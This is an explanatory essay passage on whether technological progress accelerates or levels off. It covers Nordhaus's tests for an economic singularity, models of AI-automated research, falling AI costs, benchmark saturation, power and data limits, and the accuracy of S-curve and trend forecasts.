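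Their more damaging criticism is that economists can explain anything with φ if they choose a new value for each industry and period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses -1.4 for the whole economy, compared with about 0.8 for chips. A negative φ means that even absolute gains become harder to achieve as a technology advances. A single law of accelerating returns would need φ to be at least 1 almost everywhere.

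### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Research could also become more productive without the gains showing up in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked what economic statistics should look like if fast progress in computing were about to cause explosive growth, for which he set a threshold of 20 percent a year.

Cheap computing can't do this alone, because people need food, houses and transport as well as information. Its effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another as relative prices change. If the elasticity between information capital (such as computers and software) and labour is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, information capital takes over a growing share of production, and growth accelerates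 without limit because the economy produces that capital itself.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers stays constant and capital improves by 10 percent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then explodes after about 70 years. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of growth theory, similarly concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research.

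Nordhaus applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What a coming singularity should produce | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative |
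| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Weakly positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing, visible in other industries | Negative |

The two positive trends were very slow. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would not reach the 80 percent associated with explosive growth until around 2100. In a separate test of consumer spending, the goods whose prices fell fastest took up a slightly shrinking share of people's budgets, so even rapid progress in those goods had less and less effect on overall growth. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

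These tests are strong evidence against an acceleration across the whole economy in the years they cover, but they are weaker as a forecast. Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in straight lines, although in his own model capital grows faster and faster, and growth stays unremarkable until late. The tests could have been just as reassuring in year 40 of the simulation.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updated three of Nordhaus's tests and added other indicators. In July 2026 it rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six, including output and productivity growth, as neutral. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continued upward trends that began long before modern AI. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.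 It also dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output, because explosive growth might lower that ratio instead of raising it, so Nordhaus's negative result on that test is weak evidence.

### When AI does the research

AI could supply research effort after the number of human researchers stops growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. People still have to step in when these systems fail. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

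These figures show that AI already contributes to S, but they overstate how much it speeds up research. The part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, just as the serial part of a program does when the rest is spread over many cores. If AI completed 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent. Companies also have to pay for the chips that AI runs on, so they are still buying progress with more research effort, though part of that effort now comes from computers.

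AI might also change φ. In many fields, inventors now make their first invention at a later age and work in larger teams, probably because they have more to learn before they can contribute. An AI system trained on the literature of every field could ease that burden, though nobody has yet measured such an effect. Ideas that are hard to find for other reasons, such as needing an expensive experiment, would still be hard to find.

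The more important change is that S would begin to depend on A. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers improve the software again. If AI does all the research and the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ)

The feedback has the same effect as raising φ by λ. Progress accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, which is the same as saying that

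r = λ / (1 - φ)

is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, compares the gain from extra researchers with the growing difficulty of their work. Below 1, each round of improvement brings a smaller percentage gain than the last and progress gradually slows. Above 1, each round comes faster, even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates from historical data, which have central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If λ is 1, φ is between about 0.2 and 0.5. Ideas in AI software would then be getting harder to find faster than ideas in chip-making did, but fully automating the research would still more than offset this. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise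 tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is very sensitive to r. In the simple equation above, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly three times as long when r is 1.2 as when it is 1.9, and it never happens when r is below 1. The estimates also rest on data from a period when people did almost all the research and their computing power was growing quickly. An AI workforce that expanded much faster than its computing power would work under different conditions.

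### What could hold the feedback back

AI systems that design experiments need computing power, as do the experiments themselves. If experiments must grow along with the largest AI models to be informative, the limited data available suggest that better software could not cause an explosion without more chips. If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, this limit matters much less. Chan and colleagues think researchers need more data to settle the question.

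Some of the easiest gains are also available only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Its model also includes tasks that only people can do. The condition for an explosion is then roughly

λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1 - σ)) > β

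where β is 1 - φ in the notation used so far. The first number, η, is how fast effective computing power grows as technology improves. The second is how fast the limit set by human-only tasks loosens as AI takes over more of them. Because the smaller number counts, plentiful computing can't make up for slow automation. Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and η is 1. On computing alone the left side is 0.75 and progress explodes. But if the number for human-only tasks is 0.5, the left side drops to 0.375 and progress slows down.

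Data and time could also limit progress. AI systems can test changes to software quickly and learn from the results, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so developers would struggle to make a year of progress every five weeks unless they shortened their training runs or found ways to keep improving a model after its main training. Both are plausible, but nobody knows how far either can go. Chan and colleagues judged that automation had not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

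AI could greatly speed up progress even with r below 1, as long as the number of AI researchers grows for other reasons, such as companies buying more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* works through a case with λ at 0.75 and φ at a discouraging -1.4. If the effective number of researchers grew fivefold every year for a decade, a total increase of about ten-million-fold, technology would advance only about 50-fold, though that equals more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

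## Do software and AI carry the trend on?

Kurzweil's chart tracks the price of calculations, but people buy computers to get answers. A better algorithm reaches the same answer with fewer calculations. If algorithms improve quickly enough, answers can keep getting cheaper at the rate Kurzweil predicted, even though chips have fallen behind his formula.

Kurzweil made this argument in his 2011 reply to Paul Allen, using a production-planning problem studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. With the computers and methods of 1988, solving it would have taken 82 years. By 2003 it took about a minute, which was 43 million times faster. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Over those fifteen years, hardware doubled in speed every 18 months and the algorithms every 12.

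### Was the planning problem typical?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found much smaller gains from software. In most of the areas she studied, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. If those percentages compare numbers of doublings, a thousandfold gain from hardware would come with a 32- to 1,000-fold gain from algorithms, far less than 43,000-fold.

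The choice of examples explains much of the difference. Grace found that programs for one kind of planning problem had roughly doubled in speed each year, but people had pointed to that field because it was improving so fast. Competitions are a fairer test, because the organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. In contests for programs that solve logic puzzles with true-or-false variables, performance rose by only 5 to 15 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 2 to 8 over fifteen years.

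Algorithms can also have limits as firm as Carnot's. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs just under 19 million, so by that measure sorting was mature before the first transistor.

Gains from algorithms also spread less widely than gains from hardware. A chip that is twice as fast speeds up almost every program, but a better planning algorithm doesn't improve a chess program. This objection is weaker for today's AI, because a better way to train a general-purpose model can improve all of its abilities at once.

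### Thirteen times cheaper every year

For AI, the nearest equivalent of Grötschel's calculation is the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. Under Kurzweil's formula, the price of calculations would halve every 11 months by 2025.

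The main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, answering 75 percent of the questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

That drop equals about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average, because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at 75-fold a year and the rate two years later at 4.7-fold. They suggest companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Each level of performance therefore has its own slowing curve, and the overall trend depends on models continuing to reach new levels. This resembles Kurzweil's envelope, although the pattern here is in prices, which depend on more than technology. Many AI companies also lose money, so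 investors may be paying for part of the fall.

### Separating algorithms from chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a test by the price per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and companies charge by the token. They then fitted the equation

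log(cost) = β0 + β1 × log(score/(1 - score)) + β2 × t

where t is the date in years. The second term allows for some models being better than others, so β2 measures how the cost of the same performance changes with time. A β2 of -1.6, for example, means that cost falls by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5, each year. They concentrated on models that offered the best value when they came out, since a buyer has little reason to choose the others.

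To separate the causes, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competing firms can offer the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware, a factor of 1.43, because the same computing power costs 30 percent less each year.

| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
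|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open best-value models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open models, without the hardware gain | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Implied effect of competition | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |

For GPQA Diamond, the factors of 3.2 from algorithms, 1.43 from hardware and 1.15 from competition multiply to 5.3. Algorithms therefore contribute about three times as many doublings as hardware, whereas in Grace's study they contributed at most as many.

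But the estimate is fragile. For GPQA Diamond, the 90 percent interval for the algorithmic part runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the figure fell to 0.85, which would mean that algorithms had become slightly worse. They argue that developers of the other models were pursuing different goals, such as speed. The term "algorithms" is broad here, covering better training data and the training of small models on the answers of large ones.

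Part of the gap between 13-fold and 5- to 10-fold comes from which performance levels each study covers. Gundlach and colleagues also found that cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so an average depends heavily on which levels it includes. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, whereas Roodman and Bye's continue into 2026. The methods also differ, and one unusually cheap model can shift a series of lowest costs much more than a line fitted through dozens of models. The estimates for mathematics are more consistent, with Roodman and Bye's 16- to 19-fold falling inside the other study's interval of 5- to 26-fold.

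Customers who don't keep switching to the cheapest model save much less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for the whole market, much as statisticians do for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold. Companies hardly cut the prices of existing models, so the fall came entirely from new models that offered more for a similar price. There were too few data to establish any fall in the price per completed task.

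Meanwhile, the best performance is getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because such models are larger and write out longer chains of reasoning before they answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast at a fixed cost per question. Part of the progress at the frontier therefore comes from spending more, just as chipmakers made progress by employing more researchers.

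### Does the credit belong to algorithms?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates were typically higher, so outsiders probably credited computing power with gains that came from better methods.

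Kaplan also published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The improvement must have come after pretraining. But reinforcement learning uses computing power too, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of algorithms.

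A year earlier, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had called growth in computing power "the key to AI progress". Kaplan's view is closer to this than it looks, since he still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model, so it would have mattered much less if computing power had not grown, and nobody can cleanly divide the gain between algorithms and chips.

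### Why every test levels off

No model can score more than 100 percent on a test, so scores on any single benchmark must level off, however fast AI is improving. This happened with MMLU, a popular exam. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score in 2020 was 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, but later models got only to about 90 percent, and companies then stopped reporting the scores. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so the real ceiling is near 93 percent.

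Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for this pattern. If C is a model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope, then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-α × (C - D)))

This is the logistic function again, with capability in place of time. The slope for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is 0.21. If the best model's capability rose by 14 points every year and equalled the difficulty of a test with this slope in the third of five years, the best scores over those years would be 0.3, 5, 50, 95 and 99.7 percent. Anyone watching only the score would see a breakthrough and then stagnation, although capability grew by the same amount each year.

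The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates models' capabilities from their benchmark scores by fitting a formula to many models and benchmarks at once. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one show how the two compare, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark becomes too easy to distinguish the best models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and reports scores for 264 models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

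The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, as Epoch AI found. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, slightly above that trend. A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the odds of answering correctly, because rearranging the formula gives

score / (1 - score) = e^(α × (C - D))

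A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by 19 when the slope is 0.21, but by 3 on WeirdML, a benchmark with a slope of 0.08.

Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the index grew almost twice as fast as before. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. This fits Kurzweil's idea that a new method takes over and speeds up progress, but a single acceleration doesn't show that the rate keeps rising. Epoch AI notes a similar acceleration in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. This is weaker support than it seems, because METR's measure is one of the 59 tests in the index.

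The index is an imperfect guide to maturity because developers can train for particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores. Zhu built a similar scale and removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but under two of three statistical treatments the estimated fall in prices became much smaller, because the models were now closer together on the scale. Such a scale can therefore rank models reliably without reliably measuring the rate of progress.

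A combined index can also stop working if its tests become too easy. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test is sensitive only to capabilities near its difficulty. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10 and 90 percent. If new models scored above 90 percent on every test, the index could not score them, and the lack of new scores would not be evidence that AI had stopped improving.

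### Power, chips, data and money

Progress in AI could still slow if developers ran short of the resources they use to build it, and their use of these resources is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. It also reports that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and is growing fourfold a year.

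Money is the easiest limit to work out. If Anthropic's spending starts at $40 billion a year and grows fourfold annually, it would reach about $10 trillion a year after four years. After five it would be $41 trillion, which is more than the present annual output of the United States. Growth at that rate has to end around 2030, unless AI has made the economy much larger by then. Kurzweil's model has the same problem with spending, but here it arrives much sooner because the growth is so fast.

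If budgets stopped rising, progress would slow but not stop. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With a 2.6-fold annual increase in computing capacity, the combined improvement is about 16-fold a year. If spending levelled off, capacity would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year, and the combined improvement would fall to about 9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the trend line would be only a fifth less steep. The real slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers with less new computing power could run fewer experiments.

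The supply of chips limits how fast developers can expand. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. If a company's spending grows fourfold a year while the industry's capacity grows 2.6-fold, the company must either take a larger share of the chips or pay more for them. But designers are getting more from each chip. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the memory wall has held back this use less than one might have feared.

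Building enough electricity supply for AI is a bigger problem than paying for the power. A chip that draws a kilowatt all year uses about $700 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is little next to the $26,000 price of an H100. Developers could pay several times as much for power and still find the chip worth running. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. At a kilowatt each, those chips alone need 800 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, demand for power will rise more than twentyfold in five years, faster than any large country has ever expanded its electricity supply.

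Data looked like the most serious limit a few years ago. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human writing was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Spending more money cannot make this stock grow quickly. But the three Claude Sonnets improved while their ability to predict text barely changed, which suggests that progress no longer depends only on more text. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which a computer can check if the task is a proof or a program. This works less well for tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as long-range business planning. A shortage of data could therefore make AI mature in some fields long before others.

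### How to recognize a mature AI

If the capability index stayed flat for several years while models still failed many of its tests, that would be good evidence of maturity. Models still have plenty of room to improve. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six of them on its own staff's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Falling costs alone would be a poor guide, since costs can keep falling long after performance has stopped improving, as they did for air travel. Spending gives a better clue. If developers kept doubling their budgets and the best models hardly improved, AI would be in the same position as rayon tyre cord when it neared its limit.

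Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also suggests watching the price of computing power. When algorithms improve quickly, each chip can do more valuable work, so developers bid more for chips. If chip rents fell sharply while chip factories expanded no faster than usual, buyers would probably have run out of profitable uses for better AI. In late 2026 developers still wanted more chips than they could get. The least encouraging figure is Zhu's quality-adjusted price index, which did not fall between January and July 2026. But half of its earlier fall came in two months when cheap new models appeared, so a flat half-year is not unusual for this index.

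## Can the bend in the curve be seen in advance?

A flat half-year in a price index may be noise or the start of a plateau, and forecasters can't tell which until they have later data. They face the same problem with every S-curve. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from how much growth has slowed, and early on it has hardly slowed at all. A technology that started out growing by 35 percent a year still grows by about 34 percent when it is 3 percent of the way to its ceiling, and most technologies' growth rates vary by more than one percentage point from year to year.

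The table follows three hypothetical technologies that start at 1 and initially double every two years.

| Ceiling | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 16 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 60 | 204 | 970 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 64 | 250 | 7,660 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 31,700 |

In year 12 the lowest and highest scores differ by only 6 percent. Someone who doesn't know the exact initial growth rate could attribute even that gap to slightly slower growth, since a technology with no ceiling and a doubling time of 2.03 years would also score 60.

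Small errors in measuring the slowdown become large errors in the estimated ceiling. If growth seems to have slowed by 10 percent of its original rate, give or take 5 percentage points, the ceiling lies between about 7 and 20 times the present level. If the margin is 10 points, the ceiling could be as low as 5 times the present level, or there might be no ceiling.

### How wrong a fitted ceiling can be

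Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain the estimated ceilings are. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. This is fairly accurate, but a technology that is already halfway to its ceiling can double at most once more.

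Earlier fits are much worse. Even the 75 percent uncertainty that Modis attaches to the 1.75 trillion ceiling on world population is probably too small. Modis describes the population as having reached 23 percent of that ceiling, but the six billion people alive in 2000 were less than half a percent of it. The ceiling Modis found from twentieth-century data alone is also far outside the 75 percent range. The simulations measure only the error that noise causes when growth really is logistic, not the error from choosing the wrong curve or period.

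Modis (2007), after 22 years of fitting two or three curves a day, also warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that all fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. To compensate, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

Wagenvoort found that this bias can persist even when the data cover 30 percent of the curve, and proposed a correction. The growth rate and the amount of noise are easier to estimate than the ceiling, so the forecaster can use them to simulate many histories with known ceilings. Fitting curves to these histories shows how far the estimated ceilings typically fall short, and the forecaster raises the estimate from the real data accordingly. The corrected curves for solar power and electric cars projected continued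 strong growth. People who fit S-curves in the usual way will therefore tend to predict maturity too soon, which weakens Modis's side of the argument with Kurzweil.

### Forecasts from both sides

Modis and Kurzweil both made forecasts that are now old enough to check.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use outside the US and EU | Modis: levels off at 33% | About 70% in 2025 |
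| Transistors per microprocessor | Modis: at most 8 times the 2012 level | About 19 times by 2021 |
| American economic growth | Modis: slows from 2013 | 2.4% a year in 2012–24, up from 1.8% in 2000–12 |
| Solar power | Kurzweil: able to meet all energy needs by 2028 | About 7% of electricity in 2024 |

Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to pause at 33 percent because Africa, China and India lacked the necessary infrastructure and education. He expected a new S-curve to begin after about a decade of slow growth. But there was no pause, largely because cheap smartphones reached people who had never owned a computer or a landline. His ceilings of 72 percent for the United States and about 67 percent for the European Union were also too low. More than 90 percent of people in both now use the internet.

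Modis took Intel's 2012 Poulson chip, which had 3.1 billion transistors, as evidence that the transistor curve was bending. Based on that count, the ceiling would have been about 25 billion, but the largest microprocessor of 2021 had 58 billion.

On Modis's curve, the American economy was close to its midpoint in 2013, after which its annual increases should have started to shrink. Instead they grew, from an average of $280 billion between 2000 and 2012 to about $490 billion between 2012 and 2024, in 2017 dollars. Growth had slowed, as Modis said, and is still well below the 3.5 percent or so typical of the late twentieth century, but it did not keep slowing as he expected.

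A forecaster also has to choose which data to fit. In 2007 Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its total revenue since the company began, and the two forecasts were very different. Modis preferred the second, which implied that Microsoft might already have earned half the revenue it ever would, so its yearly revenue should have been near its peak. It has since risen from $51 billion to more than $280 billion. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became, in effect, a different species, and a defender could say that cloud computing changed it that much. But nobody could have known in 2007 whether the exception would apply, so the forecast was of little use to an investor.

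Kurzweil's solar forecast went wrong in another way. He wrote in The Christian Science Monitor in 2008 that solar generation was doubling every two years and, at that rate, could meet all energy needs within 20 years. He was nearly right about the growth rate. Generation rose from about 12 terawatt-hours in 2008 to about 2,100 in 2024, a doubling every 2.1 years.

The forecast's arithmetic was wrong. At Kurzweil's rate, solar generation would double ten times in twenty years, growing by a factor of 1,024 to about 12,000 terawatt-hours in 2028. The world already uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, and much more energy in other forms. For the forecast to be right, solar power would have had to supply about 0.1 percent of all energy in 2008, but it supplied only about 0.06 percent of electricity.

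### The limits of light

Engineers can sometimes calculate a ceiling from physics instead of inferring it from a curve. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined a case in which they did this repeatedly and got it wrong. In optical lithography, chipmakers shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. The smallest feature they can print is

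resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture is a measure of the lens's size, and k1 depends on the resist, the lens and the chipmaker's skill.

In the late 1970s, experts thought k1 was about 1, the largest practical aperture was 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength was 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). That gave a limit of 1.44 microns. They expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to replace optical ones before the end of the 1980s.

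The figure for the aperture came partly from the depth of focus, the distance by which the wafer's surface can be too high or too low before the image blurs:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Part of the supposed physical limit was a manufacturing preference, because chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Setting the depth-of-focus formula equal to three times the resolution formula, with k1 at 1, gives an aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167.

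Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the resolution, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Nikon and Canon made lenses that experts had thought impossible, and the limit fell to 0.48 microns. Better resists and tighter process control then lowered k1 to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories, which brought the limit close to 0.2 microns without any change to the physics in the formula.

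When Henderson wrote, industry experts were again predicting that optical lithography would reach its limit, at 0.2 microns and within three or four years. IBM had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to the trade site SemiWiki, the X-ray effort wrongly assumed that optical machines would never get below 0.25 microns. Rothschild later observed in *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* that forecasters were still worrying about the end of the technology after more than three decades of use.

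The physicist Ronald Goossens puts k1 below 0.30 for today's most demanding work. Chipmakers also use light with a wavelength of 0.193 microns and fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, which allows an aperture of 1.35. With k1 at 0.28, the resolution is 0.04 microns, 1/36 of the limit calculated in the 1970s.

Forecasters also misjudged when the successor would arrive. In 2002 the trade journalist Hank Hogan reported that the industry expected its most advanced machines to use extreme ultraviolet light (a wavelength of about 0.013 microns) by the end of the decade. EE Journal (2014) wrote that the technology was "still not here". Mass production with it began in 2019.

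Henderson chose lithography because it had outlasted so many predictions of its end, so the case can't show how often engineers are wrong about limits. Some limits have held, and nobody has built a heat engine that beats Carnot's. But lithography does show how easily experts can mistake a component's current performance for a physical limit. The belief may even be self-fulfilling if firms stop investing in the old technology because they think it is finished.

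### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Upward bends are also hard to predict. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. Most were too low, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
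|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

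The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 also looks too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total economic output so far.

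Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. In the early part of an S-curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can be only a few doublings from a high one.

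These results are weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate technology than the number of misses suggests. Nearly all the forecasts covered the same surge, so anyone who doubted the faster trend would have been too low on most of the questions. If AI had slowed in 2025, the same people might have been too high on all of them.

### Extending the trend, with a margin of error

Another approach is to extend the existing trend and estimate its likely error, without trying to date the bend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted the rules only to earlier data and compared the forecasts with the actual costs that followed.

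Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, gave the best forecasts. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did almost as well. The two rules give nearly the same forecasts because total production usually grows exponentially. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast badly, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

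With either of the best rules, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. Information technologies improved faster than the others but followed the same rules. None of the six rules was an S-curve, so the test could not show whether adding a ceiling would have helped. Glavackij and colleagues separately tested S-curves on counts of scientific papers and found that they were mostly no more accurate than a simple statistical extrapolation. For a few emerging technologies, the S-curves' errors were about a hundred times larger.

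Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived margins of error for the version of Moore's law that uses costs. They assumed that

log cost next year = log cost this year + trend + shock

In this model a technology doesn't make up for a bad year later, so the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes in the data and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is approximately

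K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the trend, and it matters more the further ahead one looks. More past data shrinks only this second term.

Real shocks also tend to carry over into the following year, which widens the margins. If θ measures the carry-over, the squared error becomes

K² × [(1 + 2θ(m - 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) - 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

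Farmer and Lafond applied this to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over 33 years the price had fallen at a rate of 10 percent a year, with K equal to 0.15. Experience with other technologies suggested a θ of 0.63. For a forecast to 2030, τ is 17, and the formula gives a squared error of 1.07, or a standard error of 1.03 in natural logarithms. The 95 percent range extends two standard errors either side of the middle forecast, from about one-eighth of it to about eight times it.

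| Year | Middle forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

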